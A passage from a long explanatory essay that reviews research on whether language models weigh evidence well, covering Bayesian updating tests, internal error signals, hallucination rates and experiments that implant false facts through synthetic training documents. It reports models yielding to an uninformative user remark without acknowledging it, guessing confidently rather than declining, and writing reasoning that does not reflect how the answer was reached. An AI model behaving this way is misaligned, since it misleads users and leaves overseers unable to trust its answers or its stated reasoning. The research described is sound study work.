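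People averaged 71%, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Irrelevant details greatly affected people's answers. 79% of participants correctly answered that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. People who got a problem wrong were also much more likely to get it wrong again later, and would justify their answer, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

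Many models had difficulty with the same kinds of problem. Gemma 4 12B, which had an overall accuracy of 61%, matched people most closely. Studdiford and Lupyan found attention heads in it that responded to the structure of a problem, such as whether a painting is north or south of someone, and others that responded to irrelevant content, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's, while switching off the structure heads had less effect than switching off random ones.

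So the model had abstract information about the problems, but its human-like answers depended mainly on something else. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They add that anyone who treats these errors as proof that models don't really reason would have to say the same of people.

The argument works well against that inference. It is less persuasive as evidence that people and models reach their answers in the same way, since models could pick up the errors from the human-written text they learn from. Researchers cannot check this by switching off attention heads, because that test can only be run on models. The most accurate models also resembled people less, because they avoided many human mistakes, and the researchers could not examine the internals of those models to find out how they did so.

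### What a wrong answer shows

Nearly everyone given the stew problem must have known that hot food cools off the heat, yet almost all of them gave the wrong answer. They probably assumed that a story would not mention the stove unless it was heating the stew. A system can therefore fail a question consistently, and defend its answer, while having the knowledge the question was meant to test.

Misreading the prompt is the most likely explanation for many of the CoBe failures in which a model changed a cause, and it may explain much of GPT-5's poor result on contradictory premises. Researchers could test this by adding one sentence to each prompt. In CoBe, the sentence would tell the model to keep everything that happened before the change. In the test with contradictory premises, it would tell the model to accept the premise even though it is false. If scores rose sharply, the models could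 already do the reasoning but had misread the question.

A model that has a representation but fails to use it differs from one that lacks it, because it should sometimes answer the same question correctly. Lin and colleagues had their small models retry a problem until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most of the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition. When the problems contained distracting information instead, the Qwen models did worse with the method, possibly because its worked examples disrupted their usual way of reasoning, and they improved once the researchers removed those examples. The models evidently had the ability but did not use it reliably. The probe that could read a causal answer the model did not give also supports this conclusion, though that result may have reflected the wording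 of the prompts.

The case for a missing representation is strongest when the errors follow a rule simpler than the real structure, as they did with the pulleys. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did no better than chance on the systems that only looked connected, even though they could reason step by step in writing. The professor's comet may be another example, but a single story is not enough to tell. Gemini might have a good representation of what causes clouds and not have used it because magic seemed to suit the story.

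Correct answers are ambiguous too, since a model can choose the working pulley system for a false reason. The most informative tests have only one reasonable reading and an endless supply of new problems, as arithmetic in an unusual number base does. Yang and colleagues included 6,000 such problems, based on those of Wu and colleagues. Given the causal structure, GPT-5 scored 82.7 on the outcomes and Llama 4 Scout scored 52.4. GPT-5 could therefore usually set aside one of the most common rules in its training data and work out what followed. This is good evidence that a frontier model of 2025 had at least partly reached step 4, although the premise is less unfamiliar than it looks because textbooks also teach other number bases.

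## Tests of revising answers and recognising errors

A model that adds in base nine because the prompt asks it to is following an instruction, whereas accuracy-responsiveness concerns how a system weighs evidence, which can be weak, mixed or wrong. Because a model's weights are fixed during use, it can respond to evidence only in its activations and in the text it writes.

### How far three heads should move a model

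Probability theory gives an exact standard for weighing evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Three tosses all come up heads. A weighted coin does this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a fair coin with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so Bayes' rule gives

P(weighted | three heads) = 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125) ≈ 0.80.

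Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is weighted by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. If the fourth toss is a tail, the probability falls to 0.62, about what it was after the first head. A model can fail this test by moving its estimate in the wrong direction, too little or too far.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version in which the coin could have any bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, the probability of another head after h heads in t tosses is (1 + h)/(2 + t), or about 0.75 after 75 heads in 100. The researchers showed seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) one toss per turn and repeatedly asked them to predict the next. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But the smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and the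 larger ones often went to nearly 0% or 100%.

The second failure may be partly due to how the question was asked. Samanta and colleagues treated the probability a model gave to "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But someone who is sure that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads on every toss. A model that put nearly all its probability on "heads" might therefore have estimated the bias correctly.

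This objection does not apply to a second task, in which the models had to infer from a series of film ratings which of four types of viewer had produced them, and predict how that viewer would rate another film. The films had anonymous labels, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the ideal reasoner they were compared with, because it had more detailed information about each type. Even so, a model that identifies the viewer's type but makes little use of it when predicting ratings has updated only part of its representation of that viewer.

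Other studies are more favourable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models not yet trained as assistants, larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated experiments on human judgment with GPT-4o and Claude. It compared the probabilities the models reported with those implied by their earlier answers, and concluded that both people and models did the task accurately, despite statistically significant deviations.

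That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In one of the replications, 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of Claude's implied an infinite likelihood ratio, meaning the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives the other hypothesis a probability of 100% whatever its prior probability, so a model can match the rule in these cases without weighing the evidence against its prior.

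### Equal estimates with different weight behind them

A single probability also leaves out how much evidence supports it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a test of whether a model keeps that information. Suppose one model is shown 7 heads in 10 tosses and another is shown 70 in 100. If both start by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, the first should assign the next head a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.70. After ten more tosses, all tails, the first estimate should drop to 0.36 and the second only to 0.63. Because the initial estimates are so close, a model that kept only the estimate, and not the number of tosses, would get at least one of the later answers wrong.

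A good reasoner revises beliefs based on testimony in a different pattern, keeping the testimony while the evidence is compatible with it and abandoning it quickly when it is not. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time, and uninformative otherwise, states that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. The observer should start with a probability of heads of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. If eight of the next ten tosses are heads, the probability that the source was right rises to about 0.97. If only two are heads, it falls below 0.01, and the observer should drop the statement and rely on the tosses.

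An instruction to assume that a coin lands heads 80% of the time is different, because the model's answer should stay at 80% whatever the tosses show. Researchers can use this to separate responding to evidence from following instructions. They can present the same number as a record of tosses, as someone's statement or as an instruction, then supply tosses that contradict it. If a model reacts the same way to all three, it is not tracking the reasons for its answer.

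Even a perfect set of curves would support only a limited conclusion. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which an ideal predictor of text, under certain assumptions, behaves as if it were updating by Bayes' rule, and experiments that compare small transformers with exact answers in controlled tasks. According to the paper, trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction, but the theory does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Much of what a model has to revise in practice, such as its view of why a program crashes, does not come with a fixed list of hypotheses as coins and film ratings do.

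### Belief states in the activations

Many internal processes could produce the right answers, so researchers have looked for the belief itself. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used sequences produced by machines with hidden states. An observer who sees only the output of a machine with three hidden states can at best assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For one of the machines, the points that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal.

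The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded its residual stream at every position. They looked for a plane in the activations that reproduced the triangle, and found one whose pattern closely resembled the fractal. The training data contained only the symbols, not the hidden states or their probabilities. This test is more demanding than an ordinary probe for a yes-or-no property, because the activations have to place each history at the right distance from all the others. But the finding is still a decoding result from a small network trained on one task.

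*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ordinary language models. The researchers assigned common words to positions on a grid, unrelated to the words' usual meanings, and gave a model long sequences of words that traced random walks across it. As the sequence grew, the arrangement of the model's activations for the words came to match the grid. When the words already had a strong order learned in training, such as the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared in the activations alongside the old one.

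Some evidence also comes from editing models' internal states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a task in which a model infers the mean and spread of a set of numbers from examples in the prompt. The inferred values lay along smooth curves in the activations. Pushing an activation in a straight line could therefore move it off the curve and cause unintended changes, as if raising someone's estimate of the average also altered their estimate of the spread. Edits that followed the curve had fewer of these side effects. This is one more reason to treat a failed edit as weak evidence.

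In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee looked for a similar build-up in natural text. They compared the features active in matching English and French paragraphs and found more overlap in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend, so longer text alone doesn't explain the increase. They think the model's understanding of a passage becomes richer as it processes more of it. This is consistent with internal states that accumulate information, but accumulating information need not make those states more accurate.

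None of these experiments was designed to test whether activations respond to material that carries no evidence, but the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues replayed suggests that they sometimes do.

### Internal signs that an answer is wrong

In all these tests, someone else supplies the evidence. To recognise its own errors, a system needs an internal state that differs between right and wrong answers before anyone has marked them.

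The simplest such state tracks whether a name is familiar to the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined some questions and answered others. Features that produce replies such as "I can't answer that" were active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but replied that it didn't know which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

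The edit shows that the model uses this state. But the state tracks whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising his name had suppressed the default refusal. Like the thermostat with a faulty sensor, the mechanism acts reliably on a signal that is only a rough guide, in this case to whether the model knows the answer.

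Probes can also detect errors in particular answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" when naming the capital of Connecticut. The researchers also had models answer the same question many times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This sometimes selected the right answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one. The models were small, and a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on another. Models may have separate signals of correctness for different kinds of task, just as they seem to have several kinds of truth direction.

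A probe of this kind could succeed by detecting how hard a question is. Models make more errors on obscure questions, so a probe that detected obscurity would predict errors without detecting anything wrong with the particular answer. Using the probe to choose among several answers to the same question is a good control, because the difficulty stays the same.

### Whether "wait" means that something went wrong

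Reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, often backtrack, meaning that they interrupt themselves with a phrase such as "Wait, let me check that" and start again. In a real check, the model's internal state would differ between sound and faulty steps, and that difference would cause it to go back. A model could also have learned that good solutions contain the word "wait" and insert it at plausible moments. Either process could improve the final answer, since recalculating catches some errors even when the model hasn't detected one.

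Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a model's activations contain information about whether its answers are correct, which is one thing a real check requires. They trained probes to judge the model's intermediate answers, and the probes predicted well which of them were correct. When the researchers used a probe to stop the model as soon as it had probably reached the right answer, the model wrote about a quarter less text and was just as accurate. The model had been making poor use of this information, since it often went on checking an answer after its activations already indicated that the answer was correct.

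The second question is what sets off the backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of an ordinary Llama model that made a related reasoning model backtrack when they added it to that model's activations. Adding it to the ordinary model did not make that model backtrack. Training for reasoning had apparently connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. Because the researchers triggered the backtracking themselves, the experiment also shows that "wait" can appear when nothing has gone wrong. It does not show what activates the direction in normal use.

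*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether backtracking, such as writing "wait" and reconsidering, is more than a verbal habit. The researchers used probes to track which answer two large open models were heading for as they reasoned. On easy questions, the final answer was often readable from the activations long before the written reasoning indicated it, so much of the later text did not contribute to the decision. But backtracking occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also registered a large shift in the expected answer. If it were only a verbal habit, it should have appeared just as often in the other responses. However, this is a correlation across whole responses, and the shift could just as easily have followed the word "wait" as caused it.

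To test whether the internal error signal drives correction, researchers could take a correct line of reasoning, make one step wrong and compare how often the model goes back to revise in each version. They could then suppress the signal. If the difference disappeared, the signal would be driving the correction. If the model still caught the planted error, it might be detecting the contradiction in its own text. That is also a real check, but it belongs to the deployed system as much as to any single forward pass.

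### Giving way to the user

Models also change their answers because a user disagrees, so counting only the mistakes they correct can overstate how well they recognise errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the user asks "Are you sure?" after each one, and the model changes half its answers at random. It would change about 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its score would fall to about 50 even if it corrected all 10 mistakes. A model shows that it recognises errors only to the extent that it changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

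*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) traced what such pressure does inside a model. The study used stories about moral conflicts, each with an online community's verdict on whether the author was in the wrong. Two small reasoning models judged each story twice, once as written and once with the added remark "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." With the remark, agreement with the community fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for a version of Google's Gemma 4 and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

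Following the user's remark made the models less accurate. A Bayesian reasoner would move toward the view of a user who was usually right, but the researchers made the same remark about every story, so it carried no information about any of them. The models seldom acknowledged the remark's influence in their written reasoning. A search of 500 responses from each model for words such as "user" and "suggested" found 4 acknowledgements by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek, though it may have missed some.

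To locate the influence, Im and colleagues ran a model on the same story and the same written response, with and without the remark, and compared the probabilities it gave each next word. They then trained a small additional network to edit the residual stream halfway through the model, so that a run without the remark would produce the probabilities of a run with it, and vice versa. They could find the positions where an edit mattered most by removing the edits one at a time.

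Many of those positions were line breaks, indents and punctuation marks, and others lay in the question at the end of the prompt. Few were words central to the argument. In one story, the author complained about a flight delay in front of the cabin crew. An edit at a single indent, which imitated removing the user's remark, made Gemma more likely to write that the crew had treated the author "unfairly".

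The additional network might have found a route that the model doesn't use, so the researchers checked by copying real activations from one run into the other. Copying them at both the question and the filler tokens closed 16.2% of the gap between the two conditions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Copying at the same number of randomly chosen positions had an effect about two to eight times smaller. This is good evidence that the user's opinion travels partly through tokens with no meaning of their own. More than four fifths of the gap remained, though, so most of the influence takes other routes or appears at other layers.

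This result is a reason for caution when judging accuracy-responsiveness from the reasons a model gives in its text. A remark that the reasoning never mentions may cause a sentence such as "On reflection, the author was careless", even though the sentence reads like a second thought about the story. The study edited activations to imitate a user's suggestion and did not examine backtracking, so it does not show how often apparent second thoughts arise this way. The suggestion also came before the model had answered, and a model might be more or less easily swayed when a user challenges an answer it has already given.

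Conversation can introduce a similar bias. In another part of BayesBench, models read an account of a social conflict bit by bit and judged who was at fault. When they talked with the person telling the story instead of only reading the same material, they became more sympathetic to that person and played down the other party's reaction. The final verdicts may have changed little. In a medical task with the same design, talking with the patient made the models worse at judging how urgent the case was. Samanta and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

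### How often current models guess

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. For the models of late 2026, the figures that come closest to measuring this cover only how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs. It consists of difficult factual questions with short answers in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another language model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination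 rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the questions with a revised set. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new set has 3,000, and each model goes through them once. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% on this version for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its sister model, Gemini 4 Argon.

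These differences do not match the models' differences in accuracy. Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. The most accurate model listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79%. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is 67 for Fable 5.2. So about 12% of its answers were wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 had far fewer gaps in its knowledge than Argon, but it guessed in more than half of those cases. By the same arithmetic, only about 2% of Argon's answers were wrong.

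### Why a model that guesses may still register its ignorance

A high rate could mean that nothing inside the model distinguishes a known fact from a guess. It could also mean that the model has a good internal signal and answers anyway. Suppose a model faces 300 questions. Its activations correctly sort them into 100 that it has a 90% chance of getting right, 100 with a 40% chance and 100 with a 10% chance. The results depend on how confident it has to be before it answers:

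| The model answers when its chance of being right is | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 50% | 90 | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| above 30% | 130 | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| anything at all | 140 | 160 | 0 | 100% |

The internal signal is the same in all three rows. The rate changes because the threshold for answering changes, and the number of correct answers rises as the model guesses more. Jackson and colleagues note that a developer whose benchmarks count only correct answers will therefore favour the last row, and they cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that such grading keeps models guessing.

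Several results fit a threshold that can move. Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. Both settings use the same trained model, so more reasoning seems to have produced more answers that it should have withheld. In September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate on the older question set fell from 92% to 51%, with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If the newer model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost correct answers along with the wrong ones. But it may also have known more, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

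The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku give more direct support, because researchers could observe one signal overriding a signal of ignorance. The probes that picked a correct answer the model rarely gave support the same conclusion. Both results come from models that are at least two years old. Nobody has published comparable measurements inside GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the rates for these models could reflect either a good signal that the models don't use or a poor signal.

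A low rate is equally ambiguous, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero even if it couldn't distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has fewer than two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, 8%, probably because it declines nearly every question it can't answer and many that it can. The low rates of Argon and Carbon are more convincing evidence of this ability because both models also gave many correct answers. When Argon did answer, it was right roughly 96% of the time, compared with about 87% for Fable 5.2.

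The rates also depend on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Argon on the older set. A month later, its rate on the new set was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. For the revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. Some of the Argon answers previously counted as hallucinations may have been reasonable answers to bad questions.

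Asking each model for a probability with every answer would separate how well it recognises its errors from how confident it must be before it answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra gave its wrong answers a 20% chance of being right and its correct ones 90%, it would be recognising its errors and stating them anyway. If it gave both 90%, a stricter instruction to decline would remove correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

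## What training rewards, and experiments that implant false facts

A model acquires its threshold for answering during training, along with nearly everything else it represents. The essay on lukstafi's blog calls training accuracy-responsive "in a strong sense". Whether this is right depends on what training measures accuracy against, which for most of a language model's training is only text.

### What next-token loss measures

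In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts each token of a passage from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss.

Suppose the words "Bats are" occur in 100 training passages, followed by "blind" in 70 and "sighted" in 30. Bats can see. A model that gives "blind" a probability of 70% and "sighted" 30% has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible if it treats all the passages alike. A model that gives "sighted" 90% and "blind" 10% has an average loss of 1.64. Training would push the second model toward the falsehood, because the loss depends only on what people wrote.

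Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even with error-free training text, a model that fits the text well will produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. Their main example is birthdays, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. Under simplifying assumptions, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data, so if a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

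### Why prediction can reward tracking the truth

The bat example changes if the model can distinguish between kinds of writer. Suppose 75 of the passages come from casual conversation, and "blind" follows in 69 of them. The other 25 come from zoologists, and "blind" follows in only one. The model can then give "blind" a probability of 92% in the first group and 4% in the second, which reduces its average loss from 0.61 to 0.25. To do this, it needs information about both answers and which kind of writer gives each.

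The most compact way to store what different types of writer say about many topics involves something like truth. With 1,000 topics and 50 types of writer, recording each combination separately would take 50,000 entries. A model could instead store one correct answer and one popular mistake for each topic, plus a measure of reliability for each type of writer, which takes 2,050. A writer who is right about bats is more likely to be right about volcanoes, so sorting claims into true and false helps to predict what that writer will say next.

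This is a reason to expect the truth directions that probes have found, even in a model whose training never graded statements on whether they were true. But the category that helps prediction is "what careful writers agree on", which differs from truth when careful writers share a mistake. For example, doctors once attributed most stomach ulcers to stress, so a model trained only on the medical literature of the 1970s would probably represent that claim the same way as true ones.

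### Rewards for correct answers and for pleasing ones

After pretraining, developers train models further by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can calculate the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running the program. A wrong answer earns no reward even if many people repeat it, so this stage of training comes closest to rewarding accuracy about the subject itself. But the reward depends only on what the software checks. A model can earn it with a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right number, and most questions about history or medicine have no automatic check.

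For other questions, developers often rely on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes some false answers to this process, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A rater who does not look up the date of a treaty may prefer a confident wrong year to "I'm not sure".

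Training a model on raters' approval still improves its accuracy when the raters know more than the average writer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several methods of this kind make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often, so a rater who knows about bats would correct the pretrained model. They also reproduce a comparison in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. One stage of training can therefore improve a model's answers while making its confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are correct.

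### Scoring that favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers want them to do well on tests that reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

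They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering and should decline.

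The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues did not test experimentally how much of the guessing in current models comes from the scoring. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning on checkable answers when the reward is either one or zero. Such training favours correct answers over wrong ones, but it does not reward the model for reporting that it lacks an answer.

### Kelly's argument about lost sources

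Training may also keep a claim but discard the evidence behind it. Kelly argued in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* (2026) that this is unavoidable in any system that learns by compressing text. Compression keeps patterns that recur. Scholars cite in similar ways across millions of documents, so a model learns that phrases like "Smith (2019) shows" follow certain claims. But the link between that phrase and what Smith found belongs to a single text, and Kelly thinks compression does not preserve it. The model would then write "Smith (2019)" because such a citation is likely at that point, whereas a scholar writes it after reading Smith.

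He concludes that larger models will produce more accurate statements and more convincing citations but will never ground them, because a grounded claim has to come from a process that followed the evidence. He compares a grounded claim to a court transcript, which he considers reliable because of the procedures that produced it. He does not deny that a model's internal states can be about things in the world.

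The premise is too strong. Thousands of texts describe what a famous paper found, so its contents do recur, and models can recite some passages word for word. Kelly's account fits obscure sources much better, and the result about facts that appear only once supports it there.

The best reply is that a system can lose the source of a claim and still have an accurate internal state, just as most people know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering where they learned it. In a companion paper, *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly accepts that pressure to predict language has given models internal representations of truth, and that researchers can change a model's output by manipulating them. His argument therefore leaves open whether those representations match the world.

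It does identify a limit on how a model can revise them. If a journal retracts Smith's paper, a reader who remembers relying on it can drop the conclusion. A model that has kept only the conclusion has no record that it came from that paper. A deployed system can look up Smith, and Kelly credits any resulting link to the search component rather than to the language model. That distinction matters when assessing the language model alone, but a system that reads the retraction notice and corrects its answer has responded to the evidence, whichever component supplied it.

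### Implanting a false claim

Researchers can test what training responds to by training a model on text they know to be false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama much as in pretraining, on a mix of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

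The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and a few contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, the researchers also asserted each claim in a prompt and, separately, edited the weights that seemed to store the original fact.

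The trained model usually applied the claim to related tasks. The researchers asked about cakes only indirectly, by requesting code for a smart oven, safety rules for bakery kitchens or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and the model's answers tended to be consistent with hotter ovens. The false law of gravity affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge carried over to related tasks less reliably, and claims implanted by editing particular weights hardly carried over at all.

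This spread is evidence of connected representations. If the model had stored the baking temperature as an isolated entry, changing it would not have affected the answer about maintenance costs. To adjust the budget, the model has to connect heat with wear and wear with expense. Swapping "France" for "China" inside Claude similarly changed several different conclusions.

The false documents could have supplied some of those connections, because they described the claim's implications as well as the claim itself. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, answers to direct questions barely changed, but the claim influenced answers to indirect questions much more. They think variety forces the model to integrate the claim with its other knowledge. A more varied collection is also more likely to include something close to a test question. The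 prompted model also used the claim in related tasks, without any extra training, so many of the connections must already have existed.

Results were less consistent in smaller models. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports an experiment that used a probe to estimate the probability that two Llama models assigned to various statements. Training on false baking advice raised the probability of the false claim by 0.53 in the three-billion-parameter model, and that of related statements by 0.27 on average. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the claim's probability rose by 0.38, but that of the related statements did not rise. The smaller model's probabilities for unrelated statements also changed, so some of its apparent inference may have been imprecise learning. Each set had only 20 statements, and some of the related statements were only loosely connected to the claim.

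### Challenging the model

Slocum and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of the false claims. They told each model that its developers had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model largely gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents changed its answers only slightly. The trained model also kept defending the claim through a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, often citing details from the invented world. A model told to pretend the claim was true abandoned it under scrutiny, so the trained model was probably doing more than pretending.

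Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one response it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

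A model can hold to a claim under challenge and still be accuracy-responsive. Someone who had read 40,000 independent reports of the same temperature would be right to discount one sceptic. But the documents used to train the model all came from a single invented description, and the model did little to discount them. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to credit the claims to famous people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody, and the attribution made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn to weigh who is speaking, and it fits Kelly's view that training absorbs a claim and loses its source. However, all the documents about a claim agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between a reliable writer and an unreliable one.

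Existing knowledge reduced the effect of false training text more than doubtful sources did. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it. New text therefore has a weaker effect when it conflicts with what the weights already encode, which is a real but limited check of one representation against others.

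### Whether probes can tell the difference

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge. Except for the most implausible claims, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. It did much the same for the prompted model, whose answers did not hold up when challenged, so this probe result alone is weak evidence of a stable belief.

They also ran a stricter test in Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time to see whether it could classify the one left out. They included the true implants so that the probe could not simply detect which claims came from artificial documents. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about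 earlier events. This method therefore could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from knowledge.

Where the probe succeeded, it may not have detected disbelief, because part of its direction responded to how normal a text seemed, and the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes similar traces of recent training in models that had learned some of the same false claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that checking an implanted belief is as hard as checking any other, since the model might be playing a role or might hold the belief only in some contexts.

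Training on falsehoods can also make a model worse at separating true statements from false ones in general. In the larger of the smaller models tested, the average gap between the probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements started at 0.88. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents and stayed the same after training on ordinary conversations. However, training on mathematics also narrowed the gap, to 0.75, so a change of subject could explain some of the drop.

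### A model that accepts whatever the tag contains

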